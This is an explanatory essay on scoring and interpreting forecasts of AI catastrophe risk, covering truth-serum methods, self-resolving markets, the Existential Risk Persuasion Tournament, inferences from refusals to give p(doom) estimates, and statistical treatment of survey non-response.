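The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a large group of experts has to say whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 5%. They all know that the share who believe this is either 60% or 20%, and before considering their own opinions they think these are equally likely. An expert who believes "yes" now thinks there is a 75% chance that the share is 60%, and predicts a share of 50% on average. An expert who believes "no" predicts 33%. If everyone else is honest, the first part of the score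 works out as follows:

| Answer | Score if the share is 60% | Score if the share is 20% | Expected by someone who believes "yes" | Expected by someone who believes "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.34 | −0.59 | **+0.11** | −0.28 |
| "No" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | **+0.05** |

Both kinds of expert get their highest expected score by answering honestly. Even in the case where "yes" is the minority answer, experts who believe it have a higher expected score if they answer "yes".

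This works only if the group is large, everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it, and everyone expects the others to be honest. An AI researcher who thinks her view is rare, and that everyone overestimates how common it is, would do better to hide it. Even when the method works, it rewards people only for stating what they believe, and a surprisingly common belief can be false.

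Few people can follow the formula, and an incentive has little effect on people who don't understand it. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But Lehmann finds that the evidence for the whole family of methods is sparse and weak, and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

### Self-resolving markets

An ordinary prediction market pays people once the outcome is known. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) replace the outcome with the market's final forecast. Participants arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If that probability were 2%, the market would collect 50 forecasts on average.

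The last participant has seen every earlier forecast and so should be the best informed. If that person's forecast is *r*, the market pays someone who moved the forecast from *q*₀ to *q*₁

*r* ln(*q*₁/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)).

For example, someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 if the final forecast is 25% and loses 0.037 if it is 10%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, which removes the reward for everyone giving the same number.

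A participant near the end could try to profit by misleading the last forecaster, so the market pays the last few participants a flat fee. Everyone else is far enough from the end that many other people's information will outweigh any false forecast.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if there are enough informed participants and they are perfectly rational, risk-neutral and start from the same prior beliefs. Each possible piece of private information must also lead to a different forecast, so that others can work out from a forecast what the participant knows, and participants' information must be independent conditional on the true answer. AI forecasters often break this last condition because they read the same reports and charts. If ten of them raise their forecasts after reading one mistaken report, the last participant may treat this as ten pieces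 of evidence.

Experiments on related payment schemes have had mixed results. In one that Lehmann describes, people predicted the box office takings of Australian films and earned more if they were close to the median answer. They beat random guessing but were much more accurate on other questions where their pay depended on the real outcome, though those questions may have been easier. In another experiment, on low-probability events, scoring people against a combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as a Brier score did.

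### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute applied reciprocal scoring to AI risk in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change in four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. On questions that would take too long to resolve, participants had an incentive to predict one another's forecasts.

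*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, whose authors distrust the results, still calls it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind. The forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100 were:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a tournament that was meant to produce a consensus by combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much, even though participants could earn money by persuading people.

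The months of open disagreement among tournament participants are also a problem for the Bayesian truth serum and self-resolving markets, which rely on people having the same prior beliefs. Under a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, rational people who share the same prior beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. The disagreement therefore suggests that the participants started from different assumptions, reasoned imperfectly, or both. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broad differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

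In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which forecasters must predict under reciprocal scoring.

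The payment rule may also have been a poor fit for small risks. Under the squared-distance rule from the Covid-19 study, someone who reports 3% when the median is 0.38% loses the same amount as someone who reports 52.62% when the median is 50%, even though 3% is almost eight times 0.38%. An organiser could instead measure the distance between logarithms, so that an eightfold difference would reduce the payment by the same amount at any level.

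When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals, though there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

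Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
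| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These results count against the superforecasters' judgement of how fast AI would improve, but they are weak grounds for trusting the experts' 3% for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%. All four results measure much the same thing, and forecasting test scores correctly is weak evidence that someone can forecast whether people would lose control of a powerful system. Experts also overestimated progress in green technology by more than superforecasters did. Across all the resolved questions, the Institute found no significant link between accuracy and views on long-term risk.

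More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Rewarding agreement

The Olympiad forecast shows how reciprocal scoring can reward the less accurate forecaster. Suppose the superforecasters had been the reference group, and one outsider had said 50% while another said 2%. The second would have had a much worse Brier score (1.92, compared with 0.50) but a far larger reward under reciprocal scoring.

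Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the method depends on two assumptions that are doubtful for extinction from AI. The first is that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which may be false if there is hardly any evidence to find. The second is that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other, but the tournament's medians have been public since 2023. Future participants could start from those medians and adjust them slightly, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

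The formula from Karger and colleagues' model shows how strong this effect could be once people share a published number. Suppose the published median for transformative AI is 2050. A forecaster's own research points to 2040, and she considers the two equally reliable, so she believes 2045. The other forecasters also trust their own research and the published median equally, and everyone gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. She expects the others to lean towards 2050 too, and to report 2049 on average. Her best report is a quarter of 2045 plus three quarters of 2049, which is 2048. If everyone cared only about the prize, they could all report 2050, and the organiser would learn nothing from their research.

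Defenders reply that good forecasters care about being right and expect the same of each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on. This is plausible for a question like the number of Covid-19 deaths, where everyone can consult data and models, but much less so for extinction from AI, where experts and superforecasters spent months together without agreeing on what the evidence meant. An organiser can at least look for anchoring by asking people separately what they believe and what they expect others to say.

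Some evidence suggests that closeness to a consensus indicates skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed more than 40 ways of identifying good forecasters. Measures based on agreement with other forecasters ranked roughly second, behind past accuracy and ahead of personality tests and subject expertise. But researchers could test this only on questions that had resolved, and crowds tend to do well on those.

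A good reciprocal score therefore shows that a person knows what a particular group thinks. This is useful because an adviser who can predict the forecasts of both worried experts and sceptics probably understands their arguments. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends similar tests for judging which questions are informative, which explanations are insightful and which safety measures would help most. None of these scores can show that an estimate is close to the real risk, or which side is right when two camps continue to disagree.

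Any chance of checking an answer is worth using. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the organiser checks only some answers. Suppose a government wants forecasts of how much AI systems would help novices with ten different laboratory tasks, but can afford only one trial. It can collect all ten forecasts, choose one task at random to test, and pay ten times the usual reward for accuracy on that task. A risk-neutral forecaster then has the same incentive on every question as if the government were testing all ten.

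## Judging what a refusal to forecast reveals

Scoring rules only work on people who answer, and many people decline to forecast advanced AI. An abstention is a deliberate refusal to forecast, while non-response includes every missing answer, even from people who never opened the email asking for one.

People often assume that a company that won't publish its estimate of a risk has an alarming one, or that an expert who won't name a year for AGI has no idea when it will arrive. Whether they are right depends on how often companies and experts with other beliefs would also have refused.

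### The rule for silence

Silence is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an AI developer has a private estimate of the chance that its next system will cause a catastrophe, and an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that this estimate is high. She expects a developer with a high estimate to keep quiet 80% of the time and one with a low estimate to keep quiet 50% of the time. The developer declines to comment, so she should now believe

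P(high | silence) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.56 ≈ 29%.

The same sum is easier in odds. She starts at 1 to 4 and multiplies by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which is the likelihood ratio. Other silence rates give different results from the same 20%:

| Silent if the estimate is high | Silent if it is low | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is high, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
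| 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.63 | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 21% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |

If worried and relaxed developers are equally likely to keep quiet, silence is no evidence of which kind a developer is. But silence suggests a developer is relaxed if worried ones publish their fears to win support for regulation and relaxed ones don't bother, as in the third row.

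The fifth row is probably the most useful in practice. If 95% of developers with nothing to hide would refuse anyway, a refusal can raise the 20% to at most 21%, even if every dangerous developer refuses. So it helps to consider how often a developer with a low estimate would refuse before treating a refusal as a bad sign.

If a developer's silence is a reason to worry more, the fact that it answered must be a reason to worry less, even before anyone reads the answer. In the first row, a developer that publishes any estimate has only a 9% chance of having a high one, compared with 29% for a developer that stays silent. Silence happens 56% of the time and an answer 44% of the time, so the weighted average is 0.56 × 29% + 0.44 × 9%, which equals the original 20%. Someone who would worry more whether or not the developer answered is making a mistake.

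Repeated refusals add little evidence if the developer has one policy on such questions, because the outsider then learns about as much from five refusals as from one. Multiplying her odds by 1.6 for each of the five would wrongly raise her probability from 20% to 72%.

### When silence gives away the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that silence can be far more damning than this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the idea, known as unravelling. The firm with the best news will publish it, so the audience concludes that a silent firm doesn't have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to publish, and so on.

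Suppose ten developers have audited risk estimates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and each wants the public to think its risk is low. If they all keep quiet, the public assumes the average, 5.5%, so the five developers with lower estimates publish. The public now knows that the remaining estimates are between 6% and 10% and assumes 8%, so the developers at 6% and 7% publish. The average of the rest is 9%, so the developer at 8% publishes, followed by the one at 9%. The public can then infer that the last silent developer's estimate is 10%.

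Unravelling, in which developers publish their estimates because silence would be taken as bad news, requires that they can conceal an estimate but not lie about it, and that publishing costs nothing. The public also has to know that every developer has an estimate. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that unravelling stops if a silent firm may have no information.

In the same example, suppose each developer has a 50% chance of never having made an estimate. Developers at 6% or below still publish, but those at 7% or above can hide among the ones that don't know. The public's best guess for a silent developer is

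(0.5 × 5.5 + 0.05 × (7 + 8 + 9 + 10)) / (0.5 + 0.05 × 4) = 4.45 / 0.7 ≈ 6.4%.

This is stable, because a developer at 6% looks better if it publishes and one at 7% looks better if it doesn't.

| Chance that a developer has no estimate | Informed developers that keep quiet | Best guess for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% only | 10% |
| 10% | 9% and 10% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 7% to 10% | 6.4% |
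| 90% | 6% to 10% | 5.6% |

If there is even a 10% chance that a developer has made no estimate, the developer with the worst estimate gains some protection by staying silent. At 90%, its silence looks hardly worse than an average estimate. A regulator could remove this protection by requiring developers to state truthfully whether they have made an estimate before asking what it is.

Estimates of catastrophe fail another of the conditions because nobody can audit a belief about human extinction, whereas an auditor can repeat a test of whether a system helps people plan a cyberattack. A developer that privately puts the risk at 10% can announce 1%, so publishing a low figure doesn't separate safe developers from dangerous ones. The unravelling argument is therefore much stronger when a developer withholds test results than when its chief executive won't give a probability of doom.

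The argument also depends on the firm knowing what its audience wants to hear. *Silence is Safest* is about firms that don't, and AI companies are often in this position. A high risk estimate could frighten a company's investors, and a low one could convince safety researchers that it isn't taking the danger seriously. Refusing to forecast may then be safest, whatever the estimate is.

### Who stays silent in economic surveys

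Economists have studied missing forecasts for longer than AI researchers have. Every quarter since 1999, the European Central Bank has asked professional forecasters, most of them at financial institutions, about inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. Each forecaster assigns probabilities to a set of ranges, so the bank can see how unsure they are.

Participation varies a lot. López-Pérez (2015), in *Weighted Averages of Individual Measures of Uncertainty*, counts 103 forecasters who had taken part at least once, with about 60 in an average round. In the second quarter of 2005, 49 of them gave probabilities for economic growth two years ahead, but only 35 did in the next quarter.

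*Does uncertainty affect non-response to the European Central Bank's survey* (López-Pérez, 2016) examines whether uncertainty makes forecasters less likely to reply to the survey. Another version of the study, *Does Uncertainty Affect Participation in the European Central Bank's Survey* (López Pérez, 2016), describes a time-series analysis that tests how participation responds to changes in measures of uncertainty. Fewer forecasters replied when uncertainty about the economy rose, an effect López-Pérez calls statistically and economically significant. Individual forecasters who were less sure also seemed less likely to reply. He concludes that measures of uncertainty taken from the survey could be too low.

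A hypothetical panel shows how large this problem could be. Five forecasters have a typical error range of 1 percentage point and five have a range of 2 points, for an average of 1.5. Bad news then widens everyone's range by half a point, which raises the true average to 2. If the five least certain forecasters stop replying, the published average stays at 1.5, so the survey shows no change even though uncertainty has risen by a third. Central Banking's *Overconfident forecasters may be ‘overrepresented’ in ECB survey* gives a similar warning in its headline.

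Chadwick, Cherry and Galimberti studied the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's survey of households' inflation expectations from 1998 to 2022, in which an average of about 44% of respondents gave no figure. People under 25, women, people on low incomes, and Māori, Pacific and Asian respondents were more likely to give none. When the economists added estimates of the missing answers, average expected inflation fell by about 0.3 percentage points, which isn't trivial given that actual inflation averaged 2.26% over the period.

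These households became more willing to answer when inflation moved well outside the central bank's target range, which usually happens in unsettled times. In Europe, professional forecasters became less willing to answer as uncertainty rose. The most likely explanation is that the two groups decline to answer for different reasons. Most households pay little attention to inflation until prices start to jump, so they are more likely to have a view when the economy is unsettled. Professionals follow inflation all the time, so for them uncertainty mainly raises the chance of being wrong.

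How people are asked also affects whether they give a figure. After the New Zealand survey moved from telephone to online in 2018, the share giving no figure dropped to about 24%, and the gaps between men and women and between ethnic groups shrank. Much of the earlier failure to answer probably had little to do with what people believed about inflation.

Skill also influences whether people make a forecast. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones. They took a statistical model that estimates people's ability from their forecasts and added data on which questions those people had chosen to answer, which helped in judging who was good.

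This seems to conflict with the European evidence. López-Pérez cites earlier work on the same survey in which the best forecasters reported more uncertainty than their colleagues. If unsure people reply less often, we might expect the best forecasters to reply least often. But a conscientious forecaster can be both less certain than her colleagues and more likely to return the form. The next table uses invented figures to show how skill and difficulty could both affect who answers.

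| | Answers routine questions | Answers hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Good forecaster | 90% | 60% |
| Weak forecaster | 70% | 30% |

Good forecasters answer more questions than weak ones, both routine and hard, as Merkle and colleagues found, and everyone answers fewer hard questions, as in Europe. If good and weak forecasters are equally common, someone who skips a routine question has a 75% chance of being a weak forecaster, compared with 64% for someone who skips a hard one. A refusal to forecast the arrival of AGI is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than a refusal to forecast next month's inflation.

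If forecasters learn that answering more questions makes them look skilled, weak forecasters can answer everything, and tournament organisers will no longer be able to use participation to identify good forecasters.

### Reasons for refusing AI forecasts

Public argument about AI risk often centres on "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. People refuse to give one for different reasons, and each reason suggests something different about who else would have refused.

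Some people decline to forecast because they think there isn't enough evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy on these grounds. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any guess a wild one, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), but he adds that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That ranking is much more informative than his refusal to give a number. If he thought the chance of a nuclear holocaust was 2%, his p(doom) would be well below 2%.

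Others object that the question is too vague. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. More precise wording can create new problems. In a discussion titled *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, participants considered asking for the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. One objected that developers won't be using present techniques by then, so the answer could greatly overstate the risk.

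A questioner can check whether vagueness is the real reason for a refusal by offering a version of the question with a clear definition and a date. Someone who objected only to the wording should then be willing to answer, so a second refusal probably has another reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to how people use the number. In the same discussion, he said p(doom) serves socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which doesn't help people think calmly about the factual questions a forecast should rest on. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit himself by writing about humanity's chances of success in terms of remote log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Yudkowsky answered that his essay was about fighting to change those odds and didn't try to give an absolute figure.

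That reply has merit, because someone can believe that a policy would halve a risk without knowing whether the risk is 2% or 60%. A questioner who gets no answer to "How likely is it?" may get one to "Would this make it more likely, and by how much?" But Yudkowsky's refusal shouldn't change anyone's opinion of what he believes, since readers can already learn more about that from his public warnings.

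People sometimes use a p(doom) estimate to judge the person who gives it. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of asking someone who works on AI capabilities at a leading company. It treats an answer below 1% as a sign that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments, and an answer of 80% as a reason to move on to what people in that job should do. An employee with a low estimate who expects this reaction has a good reason to withhold it, so a refusal in this setting may hide a low number.

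When a company has investors to consider, a refusal to forecast may hide a high estimate of risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw this as either a communications disaster or an attempt to market the company through fear, a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

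After that reaction, an executive at any company about to sell shares would have reasons to avoid the question. A high number might scare off buyers or turn up later in a lawsuit, and a low one would look odd beside the figures colleagues had already given. Since these reasons apply whatever the executive believes, the refusal would be weak evidence about the risk.

A refusal to forecast is usually more informative when it is a change in behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk has said around 20%. If either of them stopped answering, people would reasonably wonder why, although the uproar over Hubinger's figure would be enough to explain it.

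Numbers from AI companies can also be less informative than they look. Axios points out that 10% can be a lab's shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. A researcher who says 10% may therefore believe the same thing as one who says "nobody knows."

Refusals also distort the lists of p(doom) figures that circulate online. A commenter on the forum post *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* objected that the range leaves out everyone who gives a lower number or won't give one. The commenter added that guests on AI safety podcasts and people who use the phrase "p(doom)" are a self-selected group that gives higher numbers. Someone who saw only the list would think that experts agree the risk is large and disagree only about how large.

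### People who didn't answer the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so critics have asked whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

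Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give figures for each stage:

| Stage | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Working email address | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

The subject of extinction is unlikely to have driven many people away from the survey. About 97% of the researchers who didn't take part never opened it. Their invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", so most of them can't have been reacting to the questions about extinction. Another 492 opened it and left without answering. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that these people could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Those who started answering completed an average of 96% of the questions they saw.

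Some people may have recognised the organisers. In 2022, AI Impacts sent out invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were similar, and the small differences looked like noise, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment. Payment had a clearer effect. In a 2023 pilot, researchers offered $50 were substantially more likely to respond, so the organisers offered it to everyone.

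AI Impacts also looked up the people who hadn't answered. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher risk estimates. Their lower participation would make the survey's results slightly too reassuring.

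The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk, and their median for extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%. But they did reply, and researchers who ignored the email may think differently.

For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, on a question adapted from one where AI researchers' median answer was 5%. Self-selection probably explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it, because the audience weren't AI researchers, the wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed.

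Very few people have explained why they declined. The 2024 survey, summarised in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was sent with a link for people who didn't want to take part. Of the tens of thousands of recipients, 12 used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, which were advocacy for slowing AI down and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts says this could mean that about 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, but considers that unlikely and thinks the effect would be small anyway.

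A rough calculation supports this, but only narrowly. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Suppose 10% of non-respondents stayed away because they thought the chance was below 5%, and the rest were like the respondents. Then about 53% of all the researchers contacted would put the chance at 5% or more, so the median would still be at least 5%. It would drop below 5% if more than roughly 16% of non-respondents stayed away for this reason. Two out of 12 is 17%, although 12 people are far too few to settle the matter. Even if the median did drop, it might fall only to 3% or 4%, so the survey would still show that many AI researchers take the risk seriously.

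### How far a refusal should move a reader

Refusals deserve the most attention when they come from organisations that clearly have the information and would normally share it. The table below starts from the same 20% chance that a developer's private risk estimate is high. The silence rates are invented, and a reader who knows the company can replace them with better estimates.

| The developer's behaviour | Silent if high | Silent if low | Chance it is high, given silence |
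|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing because lawyers have banned comment before a share sale | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Answers other questions about its risks but skips this one | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| Published estimates for its last three systems, then stopped without explanation | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Withholds an audited result while all its rivals publish theirs | 90% | 10% | 69% |

The last case is closest to Grossman and Milgrom's argument. Even there, the reader is far from certain, because a developer may be withholding the full result for an innocent reason that nobody outside has thought of, such as a security flaw the result would reveal.

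If an independent researcher refuses to give a probability of extinction because there is too little evidence, readers shouldn't raise or lower their own estimates in response. The refusal may justify a wider range, especially if the researcher readily forecasts other things and has studied this question closely. If the researcher never gives probabilities for anything, readers can't learn anything about AI from the refusal.

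When many people refuse to forecast, this mainly affects how much agreement a reader should infer from the remaining answers. If the least certain experts drop out, as in the European survey, the remaining forecasts will look more confident, and perhaps closer together, than expert opinion as a whole. A reader who sees a panel shrink after a surprising AI result should therefore be slow to conclude that its members have become more certain.

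One follow-up question is often enough to learn more than the refusal shows. An expert who won't give a percentage may be willing to say whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than nuclear war, or to answer anonymously. If a company won't publish an estimate, an interviewer can still ask whether it has one, who has seen it, and what result would make the company delay a release.

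## Counting missing answers in surveys, tournaments and benchmarks

An organiser who leaves missing answers out of an average treats the people who didn't answer as if they agreed, on average, with those who did. When that isn't reasonable, the organiser needs to know how far the missing answers could move the result. Much of that information has to come from the questionnaire.

### Asking the question

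If a survey has no "don't know" option, some people with no idea will answer 50%. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, reports that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin called this "total ambiguity". These answers distort the mean most when considered answers are low. If 80 of 100 experts give an average risk of 10% and the other 20 write 50% because they don't know, the mean rises from 10% to 18%.

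A "don't know" option also lets people with a rough but useful view avoid giving a number. An organiser can measure this effect by offering the option to a random half of the sample. Suppose 25% of the half without the option answer exactly 50%, while in the other half only 8% do and 30% choose "don't know". That 30% is probably made up of 17 points who would have answered 50% for lack of a view and 13 points who would have given some other number.

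A reasonable compromise is to let people decline to answer but ask them to tick a reason: too little evidence, an unclear question, a topic outside their field, or an employer who forbids them to answer. The survey can then ask them something easier, such as whether they would rule out a chance above 20%.

The organiser can ask about several dates to check whether a respondent's 50% is a considered estimate. Someone who gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, by 2045 and by 2060 implies that it has no chance of arriving between 2035 and 2060, which hardly anyone believes. The organiser can also ask directly whether 50% means "equally likely" or "no idea".

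Round numbers are a weaker sign of ignorance. Clements found that over half of the probabilities US professional forecasters gave for GDP falling in the current quarter were multiples of 10. He found little evidence that forecasters rounded more when they were less sure, though one of his models gave some support for this. Those who rounded more were less accurate, but his simulations suggested that rounding itself did little to reduce accuracy.

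Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed using a person's pattern of answers across many questions to replace each rounded answer with an interval. If someone has also answered 35% and 62%, their 50% is probably fairly precise. If they only answer 0%, 50% or 100%, their 50% could mean anything from 25% to 75%. *Survey response in probabilistic questions and its impact on inference* applies a model of such habits to Dutch employees' pension expectations. It found that people rounded a lot, gave few uninformative stock answers, and tended to stick to one way of answering. Allowing for these habits strengthened the estimated links between people's circumstances and their expectations, so an analyst who ignores them can miss real differences between groups.

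### When answers are missing at random

Statisticians call answers "missing at random" if people who answered hold similar views to non-respondents who look the same in the organiser's records. The phrase is misleading because answers can be missing at random even when one group replies far more often than another.

Suppose a survey asks 50 AI researchers and 50 economists for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

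| | Asked | Answered | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 50 | 40 | 12% |
| Economists | 50 | 20 | 6% |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 | 10% |

The 10% mean gives researchers too much weight because they replied twice as often. If answers are missing at random within each profession, the organiser can correct this by weighting the professions equally, which lowers the mean to 9%.

The correction fails if people stayed silent because of what they believe. If the 40 missing experts would have said 2% on average, the true mean is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. If they were more worried and would have said 40% on average, the true mean is 22%. The 60 answers are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which mean is right.

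*How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters* (Bürgi, 2023) reports that participants in the main US survey missed around a quarter of the possible forecasts in 2020, and that such gaps are not fully random. Studies commonly find that most individual forecasters are biased, and Bürgi's earlier work attributed this finding mainly to the gaps. For example, a forecaster who happens to miss the quarters in which everyone guessed too high can appear biased toward low forecasts.

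### Dropping, filling in and bounding

The economist Charles Manski is known for a more cautious approach, which is to calculate the range of averages the missing answers allow. In the survey above, the 60 people who answered contribute 0.6 × 10% = 6 percentage points to the overall mean. The other 40 would add between 0 points, if they all said 0%, and 40 points, if they all said 100%. The mean for all 100 experts therefore lies between 6% and 46%.

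If the organiser assumes that the missing answers lie between 0% and 20%, the 40 people contribute at most 8 points, and the range shrinks to between 6% and 14%. In general, if a share *r* of people answer with mean *m*, and the missing answers lie between *L* and *U*, the bounds are

*rm* + (1 − *r*)*L* and *rm* + (1 − *r*)*U*.

Answers to the follow-up question can replace part of the assumption with evidence. Suppose 25 of the 40 declined to give a number but ruled out anything above 20%, and 15 never replied. The upper bound is then 6 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.15 × 100 = 26%, and it requires no assumption about the 15.

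Bounds for a median are often tighter. If all 40 missing answers were at the bottom, the median of the 100 would fall between the tenth- and eleventh-lowest of the 60 answers. If they were all at the top, it would fall between the fiftieth and fifty-first. But once more than half the answers are missing, the median could be any value. At a 15% response rate, as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a mean of 10% among respondents would have bounds of 1.5% and 86.5%. Bounds this wide show that anyone reporting such a survey has to rely on assumptions about who replied.

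The other common approach is to fill the gaps with estimates, which statisticians call imputation. The crudest version replaces each missing answer with the average. This leaves the mean at 10% but makes respondents appear to agree more than they do. If the 60 answers have a standard deviation of 12 points, adding 40 copies of the average lowers it to 9.3, and an analyst who counts all 100 as real answers will report a margin of error 40% too small.

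When people answer the same question repeatedly, their earlier answers can help estimate a missing one. Suppose a panellist gave a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 when the panel's average was 20%, then skipped the next round, when the average was 28%. Carrying the old answer forward gives 30%, which ignores whatever changed the other panellists' forecasts. The method Bürgi favours adds part of the panellist's earlier gap from the average to the new average. If 70% of such a gap typically lasts from one round to the next, the estimate is 28% plus 0.7 × 10 percentage points, or 35%.

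Bürgi tested several methods of filling in missing answers by deleting 10% of the forecaster-and-date combinations from real surveys and trying to recover them. For GDP growth, his preferred method did best and carrying old answers forward did badly, but most of the preferred method's advantage disappeared once he filled any gaps a method left with the panel's average. He deleted the answers at random, so the test doesn't show how well any method recovers the views of people who don't answer because of what they believe.

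Dropping missing answers is fine when few are missing or when they are missing for reasons unrelated to the question. Imputation suits standing panels with a long record. For a one-off survey about extinction, where the main uncertainty is what the people who didn't answer think, the bounds should appear beside any single figure.

### How platforms score a skipped question

How a tournament or benchmark treats missing answers also affects who answers. The simplest rule, averaging each person's Brier score over the questions they chose, rewards people for choosing easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that, on the scale from 0 to 2, a forecaster averaging 0.32 should skip every question whose probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the probability exactly. A person who knows only that certain events happen 5% of the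 time can average 0.095 by answering only questions about those events.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) deals with this by standardising scores within each question, subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. A score of 0.30 then counts as good on a question where most people got about 0.50, and 0.05 counts as poor where most people got 0.03.

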